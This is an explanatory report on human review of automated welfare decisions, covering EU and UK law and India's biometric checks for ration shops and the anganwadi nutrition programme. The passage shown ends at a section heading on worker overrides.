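# Human review of automated welfare decisions when reviewers lack time, training and accountability

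## Human review of welfare decisions: terms and legal duties

Governments use computer systems to decide, or to help officials decide, who receives food, wages and cash benefits. Human review, in which a person checks the result and can set it aside, is a common safeguard against these systems' errors. Suppose a widow in an Indian village goes to buy her subsidised grain, and the shop's fingerprint reader finds no match because years of farm work have worn down her fingerprints. The dealer has served her for ten years and recognises her. If the rules allow it, the dealer can correct the mistake within a minute by writing her name in a paper register and handing over the grain, but may instead send her home.

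In this report, a reviewer is anyone who can set aside the automated system's result, whatever their job title. This includes a caseworker who sees a recommendation on a screen and a tribunal member who hears an appeal a year later.

### Two kinds of check, two kinds of error

The fingerprint reader performs authentication, which tests whether a person is who she claims to be. An eligibility check tests whether an identified person qualifies for the benefit, often by comparing government databases. Different evidence exposes mistakes in each. A neighbour can vouch for someone's identity, but nobody at the counter can see that a database has attached a stranger's salary to a family's record.

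Either check can lead to a wrongful denial, also called an exclusion error, in which the authorities refuse, stop or reclaim a benefit that someone is entitled to. The opposite mistake, an inclusion error, is giving a benefit to someone who is not entitled to it or who diverts it, such as a dealer who records a sale to an absent customer and sells the grain elsewhere. Measures that reduce one error can increase the other. The paper register is a fallback route, another way to receive the benefit when the automated check fails. It lets an honest dealer give the widow her grain, but it also lets a dishonest dealer invent customers.

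An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's result, even if that result was sound. Rubber-stamping is approving results without an examination that could have changed them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. A reviewer with this bias may read the right document and still accept the system's result. Rubber-stamping and automation bias are hard to tell apart afterwards because in both cases the file shows a human signature under the system's result.

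### What it takes to correct a wrongful denial

Human review corrects a wrongful denial only if the case reaches a reviewer who recognises the error, has the power to reverse it, and uses that power.

The widow could lose her grain at any of these points. After two failed attempts, she may stop coming to the shop. A new dealer may not know her and may accept the reader's result. The software may block the release of stock without a match, even when the dealer recognises her. Or the dealer may have a register but not use it, for fear that an inspector will treat any handwritten entry as a sign of theft.

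Lack of time mainly makes it harder for reviewers to recognise wrong decisions. A caseworker who has thirty seconds rather than half an hour can read the score but can't telephone an employer or ask for a payslip. Time also affects whether cases reach a reviewer at all, since a complaint can wait in a year-long backlog. It affects whether reviewers use their power to override, too, because an override usually takes longer than an approval, as the official has to write down reasons. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argued that an organisation with enough staff to examine every decision until they could justify it as their own would not need the automation. This opinion piece, which uses social network moderators as its main example, overstates the case, since software can still gather documents for people who do check everything. It does identify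 an awkward budget problem, though, because an agency that automates to save staff hours will be reluctant to spend those hours on review.

Untrained reviewers do not know which errors to look for. An official who has never learned that the matching software confuses people with similar names has no reason to doubt a match. Staff also cannot use a power they have never heard of, even if the rules give it to them. Clerks who do not know the complaints procedure cannot explain it to claimants, so fewer cases reach anyone who could help.

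Accountability is mostly a matter of who answers for which mistake. If an official overrides a denial and the claimant turns out to be ineligible, an auditor can trace the inclusion error to that official. An official who lets a wrongful denial stand will often hear nothing more about it, because the claimant gives up and the system made the original decision. It is therefore safer for officials to agree with the system. Clyde describes a related problem, in which organisations expect reviewers to take responsibility for decisions but give them no power over the process. Stricter supervision does not help by itself, because it will reduce overrides if supervisors count only overpayments. Managers who answer to nobody for wrongful denials also have little reason to keep a working complaints desk, and without one these cases never come up for review.

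### Before the decision, after a complaint, or by sample

Only review before a decision takes effect can spare the claimant the loss altogether. It also ensures that a person reviews the case, at least when the agency routes it to one. But reviewers must look at every such case, including the great majority in which nothing is wrong, which leaves less time for each.

When review follows a complaint, reviewers can focus on disputed cases, and the claimant can provide evidence that the system lacked. But this kind of review depends on the claimant, who has to learn of the decision, understand it, know where to complain and manage without the money in the meantime. People who most need the benefit may be least able to do that.

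An agency can also closely examine a sample of decisions. This is the best way to learn how often the system errs and which kinds of people its errors affect, because the sample isn't limited to people who ask for a review. Sampling doesn't help a wrongly denied person outside the sample unless the agency reopens similar cases.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

India deals with failed fingerprint checks through exception rules for particular schemes, while the European Union and the United Kingdom have general laws on automated decisions.

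Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them similarly significantly. Stopping someone's benefit would meet that description. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), generally known as the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice read this right as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person does not invoke it. The prohibition has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A welfare agency would normally rely on such a law, and the safeguards must then include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to challenge the decision.

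Much therefore depends on the meaning of "solely". If a caseworker clicks "approve" beneath every score, it is unclear whether a person has made the decision. The SCHUFA case raised a similar question about loans. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It maintained that its customers made the actual decisions.

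The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU therefore held that producing the score was itself the decision, because the bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the scoring company would not have to explain the logic involved to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not have that information.

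Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, pointed out that the Court's conclusion depended on a factual finding about how banks behave. A welfare caseworker who almost never departs from a score is much like the bank, and the caseworker's formal right to decide would not settle whether the human involvement counts. Applying the ruling to welfare is an inference, however. The case involved three separate parties, whereas an agency that runs its own scoring system cannot claim that someone else holds the explanation. The Court also did not set a rate of agreement above which human involvement stops counting. Such a rate would be hard to defend, since near-total agreement can come from an accurate score as well as from a reviewer who does not check it.

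### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. Some fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it and in these cases is the welfare agency. *Essential Services*, a European Commission guidance page, lists benefit systems that count as high-risk, including software that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit. Software that flags applications for possible fraud also counts, even though a human then assesses the claim, because a flag alone can lead to delay or suspension.

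For tools with a smaller role in the decision, human review does affect classification. Software that summarises medical reports for a case handler is not classed as high-risk, partly because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This assumes that the review happens, but a handler with forty files to clear may read only the summary, and the Act's high-risk oversight duties would not apply to the tool. The Commission's guidelines on classification may still change, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes them as a draft open to consultation.

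For systems that count as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the human oversight requirements. The provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". They concern what overseers are able to do, so a provider can meet them all even if an overseer never reverses an output. An overseer who is aware of automation bias may also still be influenced by it.

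The strictest rule in Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. It covers remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from a security camera. The European Commission does not count authentication, such as comparing a live fingerprint with the one on an identity card, because the person takes an active part in the check. A European version of the widow's fingerprint check would therefore fall outside the rule. It might also fall outside the category for benefit systems, since a fingerprint match tests identity rather than entitlement, though the Commission's guidance does not address that case.

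None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the starting date for benefit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legislators delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not change Articles 14 and 26, the main provisions on oversight. The Act will generally apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that introduces a scoring system in December 2026 and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for more than three and a half years before Article 14 applies, although the GDPR binds the agency throughout.

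### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since replaced Article 22. The new rules, in section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, came fully into force on 5 February 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked*, they largely remove the old prohibition. Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions if they inform people, hear their representations, let them contest the decision and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for especially sensitive data, including health data, so they would affect many disability benefit decisions.

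A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act does not define the phrase. It requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and it allows ministers to specify by regulation which cases do or do not qualify. Under the separate rule for the intelligence services, a decision is not "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence it. Parliament chose different words for everyone else, which suggests that an unused opportunity to intervene does not count as meaningful involvement.

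The definition matters because the safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions. An agency that can show meaningful human involvement in the initial decision does not owe the claimant these safeguards under this provision, although ordinary appeal rights may remain. The GDPR creates a similar incentive to involve a human. Clyde complained that companies could avoid the European rule by setting up a review department, without seriously reconsidering the technology.

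### What the laws require of reviewers

The AI Act is the most explicit of the three laws about the reviewer's authority. Article 14 includes the power to override, and the European Commission's *Article 26* obliges deployers to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 22 of the GDPR and the UK Act both provide for human intervention, but neither explicitly requires that the person who intervenes be able to change the result. A court might well read that requirement into the word "intervention" or "meaningful".

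The law sets few requirements for reviewers' competence. The EU AI Act requires competence but doesn't define a standard for it. The 2026 amendment adds that the general duty to support staff knowledge of AI does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any particular level of knowledge in any individual. The GDPR article and the UK provisions do not require reviewers to be trained. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, a trade article for privacy professionals, teams preparing for Article 26 point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

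None of the three laws sets a minimum review time per case or a maximum caseload, and Article 26 of the AI Act expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. The Act's requirement of "necessary support" could be read to include enough time, but the Act does not specify this. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, has criticised oversight policies for assuming that people can do the checking they are assigned. The AI Act requires deployers to monitor their systems and to keep the automatic logs under their control, generally for at least six months. An agency could use those logs to find out how many wrong results its reviewers catch, but Article 26 does not require this.

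## Fingerprint checks at ration shops in Jharkhand

European and British law does not specify how much time, training and protection a reviewer needs. In Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, ration shopkeepers were best placed to correct failed fingerprint checks, but they could profit from leaving them uncorrected.

The shops belong to the Public Distribution System (PDS), India's programme of subsidised grain for ration-card holders. The National Food Security Act of 2013 entitles most of these households to 5 kilograms of grain per member each month, at Rs 3 a kilogram for rice and Rs 2 for wheat. A dealer can sell the same grain on the open market for five to ten times as much. The economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera estimated that 44 per cent of Jharkhand's grain did not reach card holders in 2011–12. In August 2016 the state began installing fingerprint readers to stop these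 losses.

### From ration card to grain

Under the old system a household had a paper card listing its members, and any of them could collect the grain from one assigned shop. Neighbours often collected it for them. The dealer wrote each sale in a ledger that officials rarely audited.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) describes the procedure that replaced it. At least one member of the household needed an Aadhaar number, India's 12-digit identity number, which is linked to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. The household then had to link, or "seed", that number to its ration card at a special camp or a government office, without the dealer's involvement.

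At the shop, the dealer typed in the ration card number, and the device listed the people on the card who were also linked to it. The dealer selected the person at the counter, who put a finger on the scanner, and the device sent the scan to the central Aadhaar database for comparison. After three failed attempts, the customer could ask for a one-time password by text message. Once the check succeeded, the screen showed the current month's ration and anything left over from the month before. The dealer entered the quantities sold and handed over the grain. The device printed a receipt and read the transaction aloud in Hindi.

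People could drop out at any of these stages. The Wire (2017), an Indian news site, interviewed a blind man known as Surdas. Enrolment centres had repeatedly turned him away since 2009, the first because staff saw that they could not scan his eyes. His dealer stopped serving him around October 2016, and he did not receive his Aadhaar card until the end of June 2017. In the same village, a five-year-old girl was "Sundari" on her family's ration card and "Neelamani Kumari", her school name, on her Aadhaar card. The dealer noticed the difference and cut her share from the family's ration.

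People who had linked their cards could still fail the fingerprint scan because of worn skin, dirt on the glass or a lost connection. The fallback after a failed scan was a one-time password, which required a phone, and rural Jharkhand had only 40 telephone or mobile connections per 100 people in October 2017. The password was also limited to people whose names had appeared on the screen, so a household with no linked member could not reach the scan or qualify for the password.

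Some shops did not check fingerprints on the spot. The state set 81 per cent of the devices to work online and 15 per cent to work offline, and 4 per cent switched between the two. Offline devices stored fingerprints for later upload. Dealers could not choose the mode.

### The dealer's interest in a failed match

The software did not let dealers override a failed scan for a customer they recognised, but they still decided what to do next. They could suggest trying another finger, ask for another family member, tell the customer to return the next day, or say the machine had rejected the scan.

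The dealer also stood to gain from refusing customers. Until July 2017 the state sent every shop its full monthly quota, however much grain the shop had sold the month before, so the dealer could sell whatever rejected customers left behind. Drèze told The Wire that when he and Khera surveyed the state with student volunteers in June 2017, they came across dealers who pretended that a successful authentication had failed and then took the household's ration for themselves. They saw only a few such cases and did not think the practice was very widespread. It would be easy to miss, though, because a customer who is told that the match failed has little way to check.

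Nobody nearby could check the dealer's account. Shyama Singh, the elected head of a group of villages, had campaigned against ration theft before taking office. She told The Wire that if a dealer reported a failed authentication or a missing connection, "there is nothing really we can do about it". Before the machines, a village head could confirm a woman's identity by asking her neighbours, but that evidence no longer counted.

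Sundari's dealer may have had no dishonest motive. According to her father, he had known the family for years and had seen the girl many times. The dealer told The Wire that he was "just following the rules". If both accounts are true, he knew the mismatched name was an error but believed he had no authority to ignore it, so the family lost the child's share.

Residents disagreed about whether the machines had reduced ordinary theft. Singh thought dealers were now skimming less, after years when a family could lose three or four months' rations a year. Khera's team asked households how much they had received in May 2017 and before the change, and most gave the same figure for both.

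### The randomised trial

Muralidharan and colleagues could measure the devices' effects because the state let them randomise the order in which areas received them. Neither the rollout nor a related kerosene reform had begun in 17 of Jharkhand's 24 districts, and the researchers chose 10 of those 17 at random. Within the 10 districts, they randomly assigned 87 sub-districts to receive the devices early and 45 to receive them in April and May 2017. They then surveyed a panel of 3,840 PDS beneficiaries in four rounds and compared what households reported receiving with official records of what the state had sent.

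By early 2017, 91 per cent of households in the early areas reported that their shop used fingerprint authentication, compared with 6 per cent in the others. Compliance was close to full, which makes the comparison unusually clean for a programme of this size.

In the late areas, about 20 per cent of the value the state sent out never reached households, and the fingerprint checks were supposed to fix this. At most 3 per cent of the sampled cards belonged to "ghosts", the invented households usually blamed for such losses because a dealer can pocket their grain. The larger problem was that 15 per cent of households received nothing in a given month. When the researchers asked households that never collected why, only 1 per cent said they had not tried because they did not need the grain. An identity check was therefore poorly suited to the problem, since most of the missing grain belonged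 to real people who wanted it.

With the fingerprint check alone, households in early areas received on average about as much as those in late areas, and the researchers could rule out an average loss of more than 4.3 per cent of the value sent. Food security and grain quality did not measurably change. The effects were no worse where mobile signals were weak, although critics had feared they would be. But the check did not reduce leakage or save the state any money. It also doubled wasted trips to the shop, from 0.13 to 0.26 per household per month, and raised the cost of collecting a ration by 17 per cent, from Rs 41 to Rs 48.

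A small group of households lost their entire ration, which the average does not show. The probability of receiving nothing in a month rose by 2.4 percentage points. This estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, so on its own it would be weak evidence of harm, but the breakdown by household makes it more convincing. Among the 23 per cent of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their card before the trial, the probability of receiving nothing rose by 10 points, an increase of half. Linked households showed no significant change. The rise among unlinked households amounts to 2.3 points across all households, which is almost all of the overall effect. The unlinked households were also poorer and less educated.

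Muralidharan and colleagues estimate from the 2.4 points that nearly 300,000 people lost their rations because of the fingerprint requirement. They attribute this to the lack of an effective manual override for unlinked households. At this stage, paperwork that households had not completed before the machines arrived caused more hardship than worn fingerprints and failed connections did.

### Losses when the state cut deliveries to match the records

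The state also used the fingerprint records to decide how much grain to send each dealer. In July 2017 it began "reconciliation", which reduced a dealer's next delivery by the amount of grain he should still have had in stock according to the device.

Suppose a shop receives enough rice for all its customers each month and distributes 85 per cent of it. After eight months the device shows 120 per cent of a month's supply in the storeroom, so the state sends nothing. A dealer who kept the surplus can supply his customers as usual, but one who sold it has nothing to give them unless he buys grain at market prices, and the researchers heard of no dealer who did.

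The state applied this rule to everything the devices had recorded since installation. Shops in the early areas averaged 7,715 kilograms of undistributed grain over eleven months of records, and shops in the late areas averaged 3,346 kilograms over two months. The table gives the effects of both stages of the reform. The rupee figures are per ration card per month.

| | Fingerprint check alone, January–March 2017 | First month of reconciliation, early areas | First month of reconciliation, late areas |
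|---|---|---|---|
| Value the state sent to shops | up Rs 12 | down Rs 182 | down Rs 92 |
| Value households received | no significant change | down Rs 62 | down Rs 20 |
| Leakage | no significant change | down Rs 120 | down Rs 72 |
| Share receiving nothing | up 2.4 points | up 13 points | up 4.3 points |

The strongest evidence in the reform's favour is that between two-thirds and four-fifths of the first month's savings from reconciliation came from reduced leakage. Households bore the rest, and over the policy's four months their share grew to about half the savings in the early areas and a third in the late ones. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.2 and 1.7 million more people received nothing in July 2017. Including those who lost out through the fingerprint requirement, they estimate that 1.5 to 2 million people lost access at some point. Dealers and beneficiaries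 disliked reconciliation so much that the state suspended it, then brought it back the following year.

The evidence on reconciliation is a little weaker than that on the fingerprint check, because the policy began everywhere at once and the researchers had to compare each area with its own earlier trend. Two findings support their interpretation. Deliveries of salt, sugar and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, showed no similar fall, and the losses were larger in areas that the lottery had given longer records. Using that difference, the researchers estimate that if the state had ignored stock left over from before reconciliation began, it could have eliminated 77 per cent of leakage without reducing what households received. This figure is a projection, because nobody tried that approach.

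No reviewer at the counter could have fixed these losses, because the shops were short of grain. Reconciliation also made it riskier for an honest dealer to override a failed match. If he served a customer without recording the sale on the device, the state would still count that grain as his stock and deduct it from his next delivery. A paper register protects him only if someone at the food department credits the entries.

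The electronic records were also unreliable evidence of delivery. Future supplies depended on recorded sales, so customers had a reason to confirm by fingerprint that they had received more grain than they took home. Muralidharan and colleagues matched the transaction logs to their survey and found that households systematically reported receiving less than the logs showed. An official who investigated a complaint without leaving the office would find a valid fingerprint for the full ration, even if the customer had received less.

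### Overrides and failure counts in Andhra Pradesh

The same economists had earlier run a trial in Andhra Pradesh, a state in the south-east, with much better results. Over several years, the government there introduced biometric Smartcards to pay rural welfare benefits, including wages from the public jobs scheme. It allowed generous manual overrides when authentication failed, and even after two years fewer than half of payments went through the biometric check. Leakage fell, beneficiaries did not lose out, and 93 per cent of those surveyed viewed the programme favourably, compared with 44 per cent in Jharkhand.

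Muralidharan and colleagues see the overrides as one reason for the difference, which is plausible. But comparing the two states gives weaker evidence than either trial, because the states were not randomly assigned to allow overrides. Andhra Pradesh was paying cash, while Jharkhand was distributing grain. Andhra Pradesh's government moved slowly and passed the savings on to beneficiaries, while Jharkhand's moved fast and kept them. Leakage in Andhra Pradesh came mostly from ghost beneficiaries and people who had not done the work, which identity checks are good at catching. Jharkhand also ranked 17th of 19 major states on an index of government performance. Any of these differences could have produced Andhra Pradesh's better result. Nobody isolated the effect of overrides by allowing them at some Jharkhand shops and not others.

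Andhra Pradesh later put Aadhaar fingerprint checks in its ration shops. *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* (Singh and Chhatre, 2019) reports that households tried to authenticate 3.77 million ration cards between 1 and 16 December 2017, and 94,030 of them (2.5 per cent) failed. The failure rate was just over 5 per cent in the two worst districts. Mismatched biometrics caused about 92 per cent of the failures, but customers and dealers could not tell from the error messages whether the scanner was dirty or the fingerprint was poor, so they did not know what to try next.

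The count covers failed authentications, so it may include households that received their grain another way. It also leaves out people who never tried to authenticate. Only 5,264 cards failed in both November and December, which suggests that many failures were temporary and that another attempt might have succeeded. Households whose fingerprints fail every month need a permanent alternative to fingerprint checks.

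### Deaths after cancelled cards and failed checks

In September 2017, an eleven-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in Jharkhand's Simdega district. Her mother, Koili Devi, said the girl starved after officials cancelled the family's ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar, leaving them without rations for months. The state government denied that she had died of hunger and attributed her death to malaria. The next month, Ruplal Marandi, an elderly man, died in Deoghar district. His family said the ration shop had refused them grain because a fingerprint match failed. Officials again blamed illness. Activists in India's Right to Food Campaign later collected many more such cases in Jharkhand and elsewhere, which governments generally disputed.

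The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. Hunger makes people more likely to die of infections, so a diagnosis of malaria would not rule out starvation as a contributing cause. Without a prompt medical examination, nobody can settle how much hunger contributed to a particular death. Whether officials had cancelled the card and whether the family qualified for it are separate questions, which a clerk could have answered while the girl was alive.

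Muralidharan and colleagues give a rough idea of how often officials cancelled the cards of real households. Between October 2016 and May 2018, officials deleted 144,161 ration cards in the study area, 6 per cent of the total and three times the share in the previous two years. They deleted 36 per cent of unlinked cards and 2 per cent of linked ones. Unlinked cards were more likely to belong to ghost households, which was the argument for deleting them, but 88 per cent of the deleted cards belonged to genuine households. These figures are descriptive and come from outside the randomised comparison. They also don't show how many of those households still qualified for rations, since officials delete cards for other reasons too.

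A family in this position had to seek a correction at an office, because the ration shop's dealer could not restore a cancelled card. The PDS had formal complaint procedures, but according to Muralidharan and colleagues, people rarely used them and generally thought them ineffective.

### Exception rules from 2017 and 2018

Section 7 of the Aadhaar Act of 2016 lets governments require Aadhaar for welfare benefits, but it obliges them to offer another means of identification to people who have not been assigned a number. This protection covers Surdas before his enrolment, but does not clearly extend to a woman who has a number and whose fingerprint fails to match.

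On 24 October 2017, weeks after Santoshi Kumari's death, the central food department instructed states not to remove eligible households from the rolls merely because they lacked an Aadhaar number. It also told shops not to refuse grain because a ration card was not linked to Aadhaar, the network connection was poor or a fingerprint check failed, and to log these exceptional sales separately. On paper, this gave dealers the override that the Jharkhand software had lacked, but it did nothing obvious to reassure those who feared that inspectors would treat such entries as theft.

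The Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare in September 2018. Justice A.K. Sikri, who wrote for the majority, called the reports of people losing their rations "concerning" but thought that striking down the whole Act would be "throwing out the baby with the bathwater". Muralidharan and colleagues note that the ruling explicitly required governments to provide override mechanisms. The Court thus accepted the fingerprint requirement on the assumption that there would be a working fallback.

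The trial can't show whether shops complied, because its household data end in November 2017, about a month after the central instruction. Later evidence is patchy and points to uneven compliance at best. Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026), a Hindi news report, describes elderly and poor people who complained that failed biometric matches were still stopping their rations and pensions. In 2026, district offices were still announcing fallbacks as if they were new, nine years after the central government told every state to have one. These news reports can't establish how many shops ignored the rules.

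### The rules in 2026

By July 2026 the central government reported that 99.7 per cent of ration cards were linked to Aadhaar and 99.8 per cent of shops had electronic devices, according to Kashmir Life's *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked*. Unlinked cards, which caused most of the harm in the Jharkhand trial, are therefore now rare, but an individual member can still be missing from a linked card, as Sundari was.

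On 14 October 2026 the Ministry of Social Justice and Empowerment issued a notification on alternative documents. According to Patrika, officials must immediately look at other documents when a biometric check fails, and may not refuse anyone merely because of a machine's error. People without an Aadhaar number can enrol in a scheme with a voter card, ration card, tax card, driving licence or bank passbook. The ministry also called for staff training and prompt investigation of complaints. The notification describes a reviewer's job more closely than the earlier rules did, because it specifies what evidence to examine and when. But ration shops come under a different ministry, so it may not bind their dealers.

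Elsewhere, the usual response to a failed fingerprint check has been another technical check. In October 2026 the supply office in Kushinagar, a district of Uttar Pradesh, told dealers to use one-time passwords for elderly customers whose fingerprints or eye scans fail, according to Jagran (2026). Another district has put iris scanners in all 471 of its ration depots. Punjabi Jagran (2026) reports that people who had lenses implanted in their eyes after enrolling must update their Aadhaar record before they can use the scanners. Cataract surgery, which usually involves implanting a lens, is common among the elderly, so iris scans will also fail for some people whose fingerprints do not work.

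These options will help many customers and are harder to abuse than a paper register, but they don't let the dealer vouch for someone he recognises. An old woman with worn fingerprints, a lens implant and no phone can still go home without grain, even if everyone in the shop knows her.

Cardholders also have somewhat more freedom to avoid a bad dealer. Under the arrangement described in Business Today's *ATM for ration?* (2026), they no longer depend on a single shop for their whole monthly quota. Muralidharan and colleagues had suggested that this kind of choice would strengthen customers' bargaining position. It should help against a dealer who fakes fingerprint failures, since the cardholder can authenticate at another shop if one is within reach.

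Ration card cancellation has returned on a larger scale. The central government planned to disable 15.8 million "inactive" cards from October 2026 and gave holders three months to reactivate them through e-KYC, an electronic identity check (Hindustan Times, *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October*, 2026). In Jharkhand, the rule applies to cards unused for six months, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to Jagran's report from Jamshedpur (2026). In June, the newspaper Deshbandhu (2026) reported that the state had identified 802,685 cardholders who had not drawn rations for at least six months.

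Some of these cards will belong to people who have died, moved away or stopped needing the grain. But the 2017 survey found that nearly all the households that never collected rations wanted them. In the transaction records, a family that a dealer has turned away for six months looks the same as a family that does not exist. If the family was turned away because their fingerprints failed, they may fail a biometric e-KYC check too. The Tamil newspaper Daily Thanthi (2026) reported that Tamil Nadu's government instead told its officials not to stop supplies to any cardholder, including those without registered fingerprints.

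Since 1 October 2026, households have also had to complete an Aadhaar biometric check to buy cooking gas cylinders at the subsidised price. The subsidy was worth about Rs 210 on a standard cylinder in September. Customers who had already passed the check did not need to repeat it, and others can complete it on delivery, at a distributor's showroom or through a phone app. According to Prokerala's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026), the government wants to remove duplicate connections and keep household cylinders out of commercial use. Burt (2026) argued in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory* that the rule largely undermines the idea that Aadhaar is voluntary.

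A one-off check is less risky than a monthly one, since a customer who fails can try again and needs to succeed only once. The government also lets people who do not wish to complete the check buy gas in smaller cylinders at the market price, but this does not help those who want the subsidy, try to authenticate and can't. Almost 90 per cent of customers had passed by 19 September, leaving roughly 30 million who had not. The published figures do not separate those who had refused or never tried from those whose fingerprints had failed.

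## Face recognition for take-home rations at India's anganwadi centres

India's nutrition programme for mothers and young children uses face recognition to check who is collecting food. The woman who hands out the food usually wants the match to succeed, unlike a ration dealer in Jharkhand, who could profit from a failed fingerprint match. She lives in the same village as the recipients and often knows them, but since July 2025 she has had no way under the rules to act on that knowledge.

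India's Integrated Child Development Services (ICDS) programme began in 1975 and runs through about 1.4 million local centres called anganwadis. Children aged three to six eat cooked meals there. Pregnant women, breastfeeding mothers, children aged six months to three years and some adolescent girls receive packets of food to take home, such as panjiri, a wheat mix with ghee and dried fruit. The National Food Security Act gives pregnant women, breastfeeding mothers and children a legal right to this nutrition. The government introduced face recognition to stop duplicate registrations, invented beneficiaries and diversion of the food.

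### From registration to the handover of food

Anganwadi workers run the check on their phones in Poshan Tracker, an app the Ministry of Women and Child Development launched in 2021. The ministry piloted face recognition in August 2024, extended it across India as an option that December, and made it mandatory for take-home rations on 1 July 2025. Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women’s nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion* reports that on 30 June workers received messages telling them to uninstall the app and install a new version without the "skip" option.

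The ministry described the procedure to a committee of MPs in August 2025, according to 5 Dariya News' *Annapurna Devi chairs meeting of the Parliamentary Consultative Committee* (2025). Each woman registers once. The Aadhaar system sends a one-time password to the mobile number on her Aadhaar record, and she completes her e-KYC by giving it to the worker. The worker then photographs her face, and the system stores the photograph if it matches her Aadhaar record. At each later monthly distribution, the worker photographs her again and hands over the packets once the app matches the new picture to the stored one. For a young child, a parent or guardian goes through the check.

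Workers dispute the claim that the password is needed only once. A worker in Delhi told Down To Earth in 2025 that she had to enter a password at every distribution, and protesters in Assam made the same complaint in July 2026, according to The Sentinel's *Anganwadi workers in Assam mark ‘black day’ over low pay*. *When A Face Scan Decides Who Eats And Who Keeps Their Job* (Rizwan, 2025) reports from Delhi that the app asks for a password whenever a woman's e-KYC is incomplete or her Aadhaar details are out of date, which may partly explain the complaints. A woman who never completes registration would then face both steps every time.

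It is also unclear what software compares the faces. Rizwan (2026), in *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, reported that the app contains Google's ML Kit. Google replied that ML Kit can find a face in a picture but cannot tell whose it is. Decode's follow-up, *India’s Facial Recognition Drive On Hungry Children Is Erasing Them* (2026), explained that a separate, undisclosed system does the matching, so the first article went too far in describing a Google algorithm as deciding who eats. The ministry has not said whether anyone tested the matching system's accuracy on pregnant women.

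### Why pregnant women and new mothers fail the check

Both 2026 articles are part of an investigation by Decode, a section of the Indian news site BOOM. Its reporters interviewed more than 15 anganwadi workers in Bihar, Jharkhand and Karnataka, read messages from the workers' supervisors, and examined government documents. So few interviews can show how the check fails, but not how often across 1.4 million centres.

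One of the mothers in the investigation, whom Rizwan calls Renu, is 26 and lives in Jharkhand. Her Aadhaar photograph dates from when she was 18, and the software could not match it to her face ten weeks after she gave birth. The phone that receives her passwords was in Delhi with her husband, a construction worker. Either problem could have stopped her registration. She lost her place on the centre's list and, with it, her rations. Her four-year-old son's records depend on hers, so his meals and preschool place were also at risk.

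Preeti, in Bihar, was nine months pregnant and anaemic when Rizwan met her in November 2025, and she had gone without rations for four months. She had twice travelled four kilometres to update her Aadhaar photograph, and both times staff told her the server was down. She doubted a new photograph would help for long, since her face would change again after the birth.

The ministry's design only partly answers that doubt. A recent picture avoids the problem of an eight-year-old photograph, but it may show a woman early in pregnancy and the next one may show her after delivery. Karishma Thariani, a gynaecologist, told Rizwan that skin pigmentation, weight and hair can change over those months, and tend to change more where malnutrition is common. Avni, a woman in Delhi who was eight months pregnant, had completed her e-KYC but still had to come to the centre on three consecutive days before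 the app accepted her. Her stored photograph showed her in a headscarf, so the worker suggested that she cover her head again. Neelam, a worker in Bihar, said "we are just taking blind shots", and workers elsewhere ask women to take the scarf off, wipe away sweat or remove their lipstick.

Phone numbers cause problems before anyone takes a picture, because many women's Aadhaar records list a husband's number or one that no longer works. The Delhi worker who spoke to Down To Earth said that husbands at work could not always answer, and that people were wary of reading out passwords because of scams. She had sent her superiors the names of the 25 people in her area who had problems of this kind.

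The ministry knew of some of these difficulties before it removed the option to skip. In reply to a request under India's right-to-information law, it listed problems from the 2024 pilot, including phones with too little memory, difficulty receiving passwords, and the time scans took. It said it had since optimised the app.

### What the worker can and cannot override

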